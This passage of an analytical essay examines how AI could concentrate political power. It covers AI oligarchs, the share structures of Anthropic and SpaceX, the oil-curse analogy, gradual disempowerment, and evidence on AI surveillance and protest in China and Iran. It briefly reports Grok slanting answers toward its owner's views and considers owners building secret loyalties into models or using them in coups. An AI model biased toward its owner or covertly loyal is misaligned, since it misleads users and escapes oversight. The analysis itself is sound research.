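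The argument that weak states raise the risk of biological attacks rests more on reasoning than on examples. A country with few laboratories might recognise an engineered outbreak weeks late, and by then the pathogen could have crossed several borders. Weak policing might give an attacker more time to prepare. But an attacker needs equipment, steady electricity and reliable suppliers, which are scarce in the same places. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also tried to make biological weapons, worked in Japan, a rich democracy with a capable state. Low state capacity therefore predicts where an outbreak would spread unnoticed better than it predicts where someone would make the pathogen.

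### Whether AI can replace missing officials

Low state capacity protects people as well as endangering them. A government whose cameras don't work can't use them to track the opposition, and one that keeps its records on paper in district offices can't easily combine them. Many repressive governments also have too few of the clerks and officers that the Xinjiang platform relies on.

African Arguments contends that AI is removing this protection. It argues that dictatorships used to need many informants and police files, but governments can now buy some of that work as software, and AI makes "scattered records searchable". Whether the argument holds depends on the task. No weak state has yet handed all the tasks to AI, so the estimates below are inferred from what each one requires.

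| Task | What a weak state often lacks | What cheap, capable AI could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Working cameras, electricity and complete registers | Little on the street, but much more from phones and social media |
| Combining records | Clerks who can match names across files | Most of the work, once someone has digitised the files |
| Interpreting data | Analysts and translators | Most of the work in major languages, less in languages with little training data |
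| Producing propaganda | Writers and people to run the accounts | Nearly all of it |
| Maintaining equipment | Engineers and spare parts | Diagnosis and software repairs, but not batteries or cables |
| Making arrests | Obedient police, vehicles and prisons | Little without robots |

Propaganda is the most advanced use so far. CIPESA reports that supporters of Rwanda's government used large language models to mass-produce social media posts that imitated genuine public support. This required no camera network and few staff. AI has also begun to add more welcome capacity in ordinary administration. Tax authorities in Tunisia and Uganda, for example, use it to detect fraud.

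Mass detention on the scale of Xinjiang would still need thousands of officers and guards, but selective repression needs far fewer. If AI reads the messages, matches the phone numbers and identifies the 50 people who organise most protests, even a badly run police force can visit their homes. Cheap AI would therefore probably weaken the limits on selective repression first. People wrongly identified would also find it hard to correct the error. The IDS study found that none of the eleven countries gave citizens an adequate way to obtain redress for errors or abuse.

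A militia or a scam syndicate could buy the same models as the government and use them to plan, keep accounts and search stolen records. It could start without a tender, a foreign loan or a parliamentary vote. In a state that already competes with armed groups for control, AI could strengthen either side. A threat model for such a country needs separate estimates of how fast each side would adopt it.

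A government can also lose capacity that it rents. If it uses AI models on a foreign company's servers as analysts, the company can monitor their use, refuse some requests or end the contract, which may give it more control over the police than the local courts have. A government can avoid this by downloading a model with published weights and running it on its own computers. That requires a few competent engineers and a reliable power supply, which is much easier than training thousands of clerks.

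## The view that wealthy owners and AI companies are a danger of their own

A foreign company that can switch off a police force's AI has political power that no voter gave it, and so do the people who control it. Some writers therefore treat rich owners and AI companies as actors in their own right under every kind of government. They think regime type matters mostly because it affects what owners can do with their power and who can take it from them.

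### What makes someone an oligarch

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enough material resources to defend or increase their own wealth or protect their social position. This is narrower than the usage in newspapers, which often call any rich person with political friends an oligarch. Under Winters's definition, a general or party leader is an oligarch only if he is also very rich. Winters defines oligarchy itself as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors", as quoted in a review of the book in the French online journal La Vie des idées. Oligarchs thus get their power from their wealth and use that power to defend it.

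Winters describes four types of oligarchy, which differ mainly in who holds the means of coercion, such as soldiers and police. The AI equivalents in the last column are inferences from his definitions.

| Type | Who holds the means of coercion | Winters's examples | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch has his own fighters | Ancient Danish chiefdoms, medieval Europe | Company owners with private drone forces |
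| Ruling | The oligarchs govern together and limit each other's use of force | Classical Athens, the Roman Republic | A council of company heads that commands the army |
| Sultanistic | One ruler dominates the other oligarchs through force and rewards | Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Marcos | A president who decides which AI companies prosper |
| Civil | The state, which enforces property rights by law | The United States, Singapore | Owners who rely on courts, contracts and lobbyists |

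The owners of American AI companies are civil oligarchs today. They have no soldiers, and they need the state to protect their data centres and enforce their contracts. Winters argues that such oligarchs no longer worry much about losing their property, so they concentrate on using lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low. AI owners also want to keep their freedom to train and sell models.

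Powerful AI could move wealthy owners into another type of oligarchy. In Winters's account, the Roman system broke down when men like Julius Caesar gained personal command of large parts of the army. An owner whose AI could design and run a private robot force would be in a similar position. Forethought describes this as one route to a coup.

The reviewer's main criticism is that Winters assumes, without proving it, that oligarchs are trying to defend their wealth. This matters for AI because some founders seem to care more about how the technology develops than about money. A founder who gives away a fortune may keep the power that came with it, so a threat model should start with what an owner controls.

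### Four routes from ownership to political power

An owner can influence what a widely used model tells people. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI and the social network X. According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), about 117 million people a month use the AI features of its chatbot Grok, and X has about 550 million monthly users. In May 2025, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Two months later, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model was trying to align itself with the company's views.

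There is no public evidence that Musk ordered either behaviour, or that either one changed how anyone voted. But the episodes show that one change to a model's instructions can affect millions of conversations. Both problems were crude enough for users to notice. A slight, consistent slant in answers about a tax or a candidate would be much harder to detect.

A second route is a government's dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2025, for example, after President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The American government has so far had more choice among AI suppliers. It was able to tell its agencies to phase out Anthropic's products because other companies sold comparable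 models. If one developer pulled far ahead, replacing it would be much harder.

AI companies also depend on each other. *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so Musk supplies one of his competitors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. This dependence gives the owners of data centres some power over the owners of models.

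Lobbying and political funding are the best documented route, and neither requires AI. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections and then worked in the White House as a senior adviser to Trump. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) explains that SpaceX's filing lists that job among the risks to investors, but as an example of how other work distracts Musk from the company. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

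That opposition fits Winters's view that the very rich agree about protecting their wealth and compete over most other things. His reviewer doubts that this competition protects democracy, because few billionaires who enter politics face a rival billionaire. Rivals do face each other in American AI policy, but with unequal sums of money, and the public chose neither side.

The fourth route is private use of AI labour. An owner could assign thousands of copies of an unreleased model to draft laws, plan campaigns or search for damaging facts about opponents. The known uses are commercial. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Political use is still a prediction. Outsiders would have trouble detecting it because an owner who runs his own model on his own computers need not tell anyone,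 whereas donations and contracts usually leave records.

### Who controls Anthropic and SpaceX

All four routes depend on who can give orders inside the company and who can dismiss that person. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
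|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
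| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98 percent and still keep their say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

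No single founder, including Amodei, controls Anthropic under these rules. The trust chooses most of the directors who supervise him. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

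The trust's power is also limited. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders can't fully check how that would work, because the trust's governing agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company shortly before the filing.

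According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety, but also protects the founders from investors who think they are being reckless.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. SpaceX estimated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would have 82.4 percent of the votes after the company's share sale, although he owned about 42 percent of the equity according to Fortune (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he could not be removed without his own vote. CII (2026), an American association of large investors, objected that the extra votes have no time limit.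 It recommends that companies end such arrangements within seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

Neither company's share structure would stop its chief executive from ordering staff to build a secret loyalty into a model. At Anthropic, a director or founder who discovered the plan could try to have the board dismiss the chief executive. A SpaceX director who discovered one could resign or inform the police or the press, but could not outvote Musk. Both companies' rules work only if courts enforce them. A government that controlled the courts could ignore Anthropic's trust and appoint its own managers.

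### The comparison with oil states

Some writers worry less about what owners will do to people than about whether owners will still need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Their argument starts from two reasons governments and companies invest in ordinary people.

1. People's work brings in taxes and profits, so schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves.
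2. People can vote, strike or revolt, so those in power have to take account of them.
3. A government that lives on oil loses much of the first reason, because its money comes from the ground.
4. AI that can do most jobs would have the same effect on a whole economy, and its owners would collect the income.
5. Governments would tax those owners and have little financial reason to educate or support anyone else.

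Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect revenue from AI companies to push other countries towards similar shares. They also think AI would be worse than oil, because it doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

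Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. The Intelligence Curse cites research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were poor autocracies in the 1970s and kept the same rulers for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

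Eibl and Hertog argue that some autocracies, like Oman, provide generous welfare because the threat of revolt gave their rulers a reason to win public support. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse, and point to Norway, which already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil.

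### What the evidence on oil supports

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had found no such effect in data from 1800 to 2006, using models that allowed for lasting differences between countries. Andersen and Ross replied that this might be right for the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies used to take much of the oil income, and that the harm began when governments in developing countries captured it.

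*Crude Democracy*, a book by the political scientist Thad Dunning, argues that oil can promote both autocracy and democracy. It gives a ruler money to stay in power, but it also reduces the need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to fear democracy.

Both explanations depend on who receives the income, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. Private companies earn most of the income from AI today, much as foreign companies once did from oil. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger of a government that doesn't need its citizens would grow if the state took over the AI companies or lived mainly on taxing them. Dunning's more hopeful mechanism may not work for AI, because a government that lived on AI income would be taxing some of the richest people in the country, giving them a strong reason to resist democracy.

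AI profits may also be less secure than oil profits, because a model can lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Oil in the ground keeps its value even when a neighbour gets more efficient drills. If competition stays strong, the lasting income from AI may go to the owners of chips, land and electricity instead.

The evidence on oil is somewhat reassuring for established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that most others suffered after finding oil. But people in those countries still had other jobs, so they still paid taxes and could threaten to strike. AI that replaced most workers would remove that part of what protected these democracies.

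### Losing influence without an oligarch

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a wider danger that doesn't depend on a greedy owner. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people to work, create and govern. As AI takes over these tasks, people could lose influence over all three, even if each replacement looks sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a sudden advance in AI and could end in catastrophe.

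The owners might lose influence too. A chief executive who reviews every decision his AI makes could lose business to one who doesn't, and this pressure could continue until no owner really directs his own company. Breaking up the largest AI companies would do little to prevent this and could make the competition worse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because people lose their jobs before they lose their votes. In a democracy, a majority that saw what was happening could still slow AI down or claim part of its profits, an opportunity that people in a closed autocracy would not have.

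### Companies without armies

The main objection to treating AI companies as a separate danger is that they lack an army, public legitimacy and the legal right to use force. Amodei ranks them last partly for this reason. A company that tried to govern a city by itself would soon face the police, and its own employees might refuse to help.

However, an owner may be able to use a state's army and legal authority instead of building his own. Britain's East India Company had roughly 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, but it held territory under British charters and laws. According to the La Vie des idées review, Silvio Berlusconi used his business empire to become prime minister of Italy and then used the office to defend his fortune. An AI owner could offer a president loyal military systems, flattering answers from a popular chatbot or unlimited staff work in return for contracts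 and protection from regulators.

The owner may not control such an alliance. Musk had given Trump a great deal of money and had worked in the White House, yet he backed down from his threat to decommission the Dragon spacecraft. Trump could cancel contracts and order investigations, while Musk's main threat would also have hurt his own company. A threat model should include the alliance as an actor separate from the government and the company, because each partner supplies something the other lacks and either may end up in control.

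### The same owner under three kinds of government

According to Winters, oligarchs can face threats from the poor, from other oligarchs and from a ruler. Which of these is the main threat depends heavily on the political system.

| | Strong autocrat | Weak state | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat to the owner | The ruler | Armed rivals | Taxes, regulation and lawsuits |
| Usual defence | Loyalty, and a share for the ruler's family | Guards, militias and bribes | Lawyers, lobbyists and donations |
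| What powerful AI would add | Usefulness to the ruler, who may then seize it | Staff and weapons to match the government's | Influence over voters and over agencies that depend on the AI |
| Who could stop the owner | The ruler | A stronger armed group or a foreign supplier | Courts, voters and competitors |

A strong autocrat leaves private owners little independence. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a huge share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Ma was then rarely seen in public for months. An AI owner in his position is more likely to be used by the regime than to threaten it. But the fall of a strong ruler can free the oligarchs beneath him. Winters writes that Indonesia and the Philippines gained lively freedoms after their dictators fell, but that oligarchs "thoroughly captured" their elections.

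In a weak state, the people who run scam compounds under a militia's protection already resemble Winters's warring oligarchs, although they use other companies' AI models and don't own any.

Democracies give owners the safest property rights, which allows them to build large companies and refuse a president's demands. The same security also makes any danger they pose more independent of the government. Winters's evidence from the United States shows that owners have so far used it to lower their taxes. The taxes that the 400 people with the highest incomes actually paid fell even faster than the official rates.

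Some wealthy owners also want to govern. Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgia's richest man, founded the Georgian Dream party and became prime minister after it won the 2012 election. He left office a year later, but Georgians widely regard him as the country's real ruler. Georgian Dream is still in power, and V-Dem now classifies Georgia as an electoral autocracy.

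## Does AI surveillance suppress dissent?

People who fear that AI could make an autocracy permanent assume that surveillance helps rulers stay in power. Arrests alone can't show this, because police may identify people after one protest without making the next less likely. The best studies suggest that face recognition makes local protests in China less common. But it didn't prevent nationwide protests there in 2022, and Iran's cameras didn't prevent a much larger uprising in January 2026.

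### Weather, protests and police purchases in China

The main quantitative study is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It uses data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It also identifies about 28,000 contracts between face-recognition companies and police or other security agencies, out of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract, with a city police department in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

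The economists first tested whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of AI in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest. To rule out a hidden common cause, such as fast economic growth, they also repeated the test using only unrest predicted by local weather. This gave a larger estimate, 0.35 to 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

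It is harder to test whether the purchases reduce later unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and his co-authors instead tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other local and seasonal factors

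A negative c means that AI weakens the effect of the weather. The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that AI was just a sign of a well-run local government.

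The estimate's margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The weather varies by chance, but police choose how much AI to buy, and those who bought a lot may also have recruited more informants, who could account for some of the reduction. Officials who invest in surveillance may also keep protests out of the news reports used to count them. The economists reply that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

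The study's use of weather also limits what it can show. Weather predicted unrest well only when combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, so the study mainly tests whether AI stops unrest from spreading to another place. It covers only China and ends before the protests of 2022. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests primarily on AI.

### Later tests in China and elsewhere

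A newer Chinese study supports the main result with different protest data. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone did not reliably change the total number of protests in a city. They reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored places, but some protests may have just moved a few streets away.

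The paper's explanation is that face recognition lets the authorities find organisers and stop them before a protest grows. But the published summary reports only an association, and cities with face recognition may differ from others in other ways. Face recognition is again measured by purchases, which don't show how police use the systems.

Fewer protests may also mean more repression. Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who doesn't know how each citizen feels about the regime can't target his opponents precisely and has to buy support from a wider public. Digital surveillance gives him some of that information. After Chinese counties introduced it, they arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods than would otherwise be expected. The shortfall in public goods is an early, small version of the neglect that Drago and Laine fear from AI.

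The best evidence from outside China concerns speech. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, in which signals of surveillance made people censor themselves on political subjects. Saying less in a survey is a much smaller step than staying home from a protest, but self-censorship could still hinder protest because organisers need people who will talk to each other.

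Dictatorships that use digital repression tend to face a lower risk of protest, but digital repression includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. These dictatorships also tend to use more violent repression. No cross-country study has repeated the test of face recognition done in China. The Diplomat (2024) argues that China's control also depends on party organisation, so the result may not transfer to countries that buy Chinese hardware.

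### Why protest counts are hard to interpret

Carrozza and colleagues point out that public dissent in China kept rising while surveillance expanded. Their data come from the China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that recorded 15,820 cases of dissent between June 2022 and June 2026. But economic grievances were also growing, so dissent might have risen even more without surveillance. Freedom House (2026) counted 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier.

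In the next figures, by contrast, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests from April to June, 45 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. It attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by an estimated 50 percent. AI surveillance therefore can't be credited with the whole decline, because some protests took place but went uncounted when posts about them were deleted.

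Homeowners, workers and rural residents led more than three-quarters of the recorded protests. Many of these people want wages or lower property fees, and they may have little to fear from being identified. Their protests are weaker evidence of whether surveillance can prevent an organised opposition from forming.

### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI can't deliver predictive control over a whole population. A system that looks for future troublemakers gives each person a score, and officials decide how high the score must be before they act. If they set the threshold low, they catch more opponents but also more innocent people, and if they raise it to spare the innocent, they miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma".

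The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 100 are real threats to the regime, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It catches 99 of the 100 threats but also wrongly flags 9,999 other people, so only about 1 percent of the people it flags are threats.

| | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
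|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false positives | 98 | 2,000 | About 5% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works much better when police already have a suspect. Identifying a known face doesn't require predicting what a million strangers will do. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

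That narrower ability may be enough for many rulers. If most protests depend on a few organisers whom the police already know, the police can follow those people and ignore everyone else. The calibration dilemma therefore limits rulers much more in predicting new opponents than in repressing existing ones.

### Whether better AI helps

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more computing power can't change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true for a test of fixed accuracy, but better AI could make the test more accurate or add a second one. As the table shows, a second test of the same accuracy raises the share of real threats among those flagged from about 1 percent to about 50 percent if its errors are independent of the first test's. Someone would still have to choose a threshold, but a bad choice would have much smaller consequences.

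In practice, the errors would often be related. A nurse who treats injured protesters may visit the same places and message the same people as an organiser, so a test based on location and another based on messages could both flag her. If the second test repeats only a fifth of the first test's false positives, the share of real threats among people flagged by both falls to about 5 percent.

Falsified data causes a similar problem. Local officials in China must meet stability targets, so they may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant. If an officer invents a report about a neighbour, any number of tests that use the report may all flag the neighbour as dangerous.

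People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They invent new slang or leave their phones at home, so a test that was once 99 percent accurate becomes less accurate. The government may not notice. It can check whether a camera matched the right face, but when it detains someone for what he might do, it never learns whether he would have done it.

Cheap AI would help most with reviewing the flagged cases. The same test would flag about 14 million of China's 1.4 billion people. At an hour per case, roughly 7,000 human analysts could review them in a year, a staff China could easily afford. Weekly scans would require more than 360,000 analysts if each alert needed a fresh review. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute this bottleneck to keeping humans involved.

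AI reviewers could remove much of that bottleneck. They could read a flagged person's messages, compare them with travel and payment records, and look for an innocent explanation. They might also collect new evidence by chatting with the person under a false identity, which would make their errors less dependent on the original data. They would still struggle to predict a spontaneous protest by people angered by something that happened that morning.

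A regime that doesn't care about innocent people may not bother with the second test. In the example, detaining everyone flagged means detaining 101 innocent people for each real threat. A ruler would accept this if he thought one missed threat would hurt him more than 101 wrongful detentions. He could also choose a measure that takes fewer resources than prison, such as a police visit or a travel ban. The authorities in Xinjiang built a mass detention system on crude indicators, which suggests they weren't very worried about false positives.

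Mistakes can still hurt such a regime. Punishing people at random teaches everyone that obedience won't keep them safe, which gives them less reason to obey. Police who are busy with 9,999 innocent people may also fail to stop the 99 threats they have already found.

### China's health codes

China tried automated control on most of its population during the COVID-19 pandemic. A health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Large technology companies such as Alibaba helped run the system. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

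In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned some depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure that damaged trust in the codes. Unlike with a false positive, better prediction would have made no difference, because the officials knew whom they wanted to stop and deliberately gave them a false result. The tactic didn't end the dispute, and a protest over the frozen accounts turned violent that July.

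In October 2022, someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the surveillance state and called for an end to dictatorship. Protests against lockdowns spread to several cities in November. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no words for censors to ban. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest relaxation of pandemic rules so far. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

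Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people rebel and then abruptly loosens it. The protests show that a closed autocracy can face serious consequences for controlling too many people at once. They are weaker evidence about errors in AI, because lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods without needing to classify individuals, and the economic damage would have put the government under pressure even if every health code had been right.

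The episode is consistent with the findings of *AI-tocracy*. Face recognition may prevent a local protest but do little to stop protests when people in many cities share the same grievance. It can also help police find the participants later, so a system that fails to stop one wave of protests may make the next one harder to organise.

### Iran from the hijab cameras to the uprising

After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras with AI to find women who broke the hair-covering rules. UN investigators also condemned the government's online and app-based repression, according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025). Many women kept going out with their hair uncovered. Because they did so in public, each woman who went unpunished gave others a reason to doubt that the cameras mattered.

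New protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 over economic grievances and turned into a movement against the Islamic Republic, with huge rallies on 8 January. Millions took part across all 31 provinces, and the protests were the largest since the 1979 revolution. The authorities cut off the internet, and security forces shot protesters. The crowds were much smaller from 11 to 13 January, and observers recorded only one protest in the following two weeks, although the blackout hid much of what happened.

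Estimates of the number killed range from about 3,100 to 36,500. The government published its figure of 3,117 on 21 January. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) rejected this as not credible. The organisation had already documented at least 3,428 killings and thought the real number was significantly higher. By September it had published a list of more than 4,200 victims after months of checking their identities, according to Radio Farda (2026).

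HRANA, a rights group based in the United States, had confirmed 6,126 deaths in Iran's protest crackdown by 27 January 2026. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) notes that HRANA's activists in Iran verify each death and that its counts were accurate in earlier unrest, but the Associated Press could not check this count. HRANA was also investigating more than 17,000 other possible deaths, according to Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026).

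The highest figure, 36,500 killed in two days, appears in *36,500 deaths in context* (Anvari, 2026), from Iran International, a broadcaster that opposes the Iranian government. *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim* (Salari, 2026) reports other estimates of similar size.

The lists of victims make the official toll look too low, and they are probably incomplete because many families are afraid to speak. A UN special rapporteur found fear of reprisals more widespread than before the protests, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026). The confirmed deaths support a toll of at least several thousand, while figures above 30,000 are much less certain. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that security forces had killed people on a "massive scale" in every province, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*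 (2026).

*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) reports an MIT economist's view that autocracies may start to look less violent because technology will help them prevent unrest. But Iran became more violent. Its crackdown on protests in 2022 killed hundreds of people, and Amnesty International saw the "same hallmarks" on a wider scale in 2026, according to *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026).

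The protests in Iran are good evidence that cameras don't always prevent unrest, and the regime survived them because enough armed men were willing to shoot protesters. They are weaker evidence about the systems that Beraja and his co-authors studied, because Iran mainly used its cameras to find women with uncovered hair, not people organising protests. Iran also had a serious economic crisis, and nobody knows how many people would have protested without the cameras.

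### How false positives cost rulers

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to create a backlash, but how much it hurts a ruler depends on what the people wrongly flagged can do about it. The following comparison is inferred from the institutions of each kind of regime.

| | Closed autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What victims can do | Petition officials, post complaints until censors delete them, or protest | The same, and vote for an opposition that isn't allowed to win | Sue, go to the press, and vote the government out |
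| Main cost to the ruler | Unrest, if errors affect many people at once | Unrest, and an election that takes more fraud to win | Court orders, compensation and lost votes |
| Whom the ruler can flag most cheaply | Minorities and isolated dissidents | Opposition activists | Non-citizens and unpopular minorities |
| When the cost is highest | When errors reach the majority | Around elections | Whenever victims can prove the error |

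In a closed autocracy, the danger that surveillance errors pose to the ruler depends less on their number than on who suffers them. Mass detention in Xinjiang fell mostly on minorities whom other Chinese citizens had little opportunity to defend. The pandemic controls affected people everywhere, including loyal party supporters, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks of the protests. A ruler who understands this could set a low threshold for acting against a minority and a high one for everyone else.

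An electoral autocrat has to time arrests more carefully. The arrests of past protesters before holidays in Moscow are one example. Arresting a few hundred known activists carries little risk, but wrongly detaining thousands of ordinary voters just before an election could turn a vote the ruler can manage into an obvious fraud. Iran, also an electoral autocracy, shows that a ruler may survive even a very large backlash if the security forces obey him.

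Democracies hold governments accountable for individual errors. A public audit reported Flock's false alarms in Los Angeles, and Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after a pilot. Errors on that scale would have drawn little attention in Xinjiang. But a democratic government may face few consequences for errors that affect people who can't vote or sue, such as the Palestinians whom Lavender flagged.

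Better AI would therefore have different effects under different regimes. A democracy could use a second test to protect innocent people and make a surveillance system more acceptable, while a closed autocracy could use it to spare its supporters. That would remove one of the few reasons the autocracy has to loosen its control.

### What evidence would settle the question

To test whether AI surveillance suppresses dissent, researchers need cases in which chance determines which places have it. For example, a government might install cameras in districts chosen by lottery, or a supplier's bankruptcy might shut down face recognition in some cities but not in others. If protests then became more common only in the cities that lost the system, it would be hard to attribute their earlier, lower level of protest to informants or good local government.

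Researchers would also need a count of protests that censors can't change, perhaps from satellite images or leaked police records. Following the same places for ten years would show whether surveillance prevents protests or only delays them until they are larger. Repeating the study in countries that bought Chinese equipment but lack a party organisation like China's would show how much the equipment alone reduces protest.

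The calibration dilemma needs a different test. A leaked list of flagged people, with a record of what they did later, would show the actual rate of false positives. If Anastasopoulos and Lian are right, places with more wrongly flagged people should have more protests afterwards. If those places have few protests, the errors may be frightening people more than they anger them, and the dilemma would be much less of a problem for autocrats.

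## Does AI free rulers from the people they depend on?

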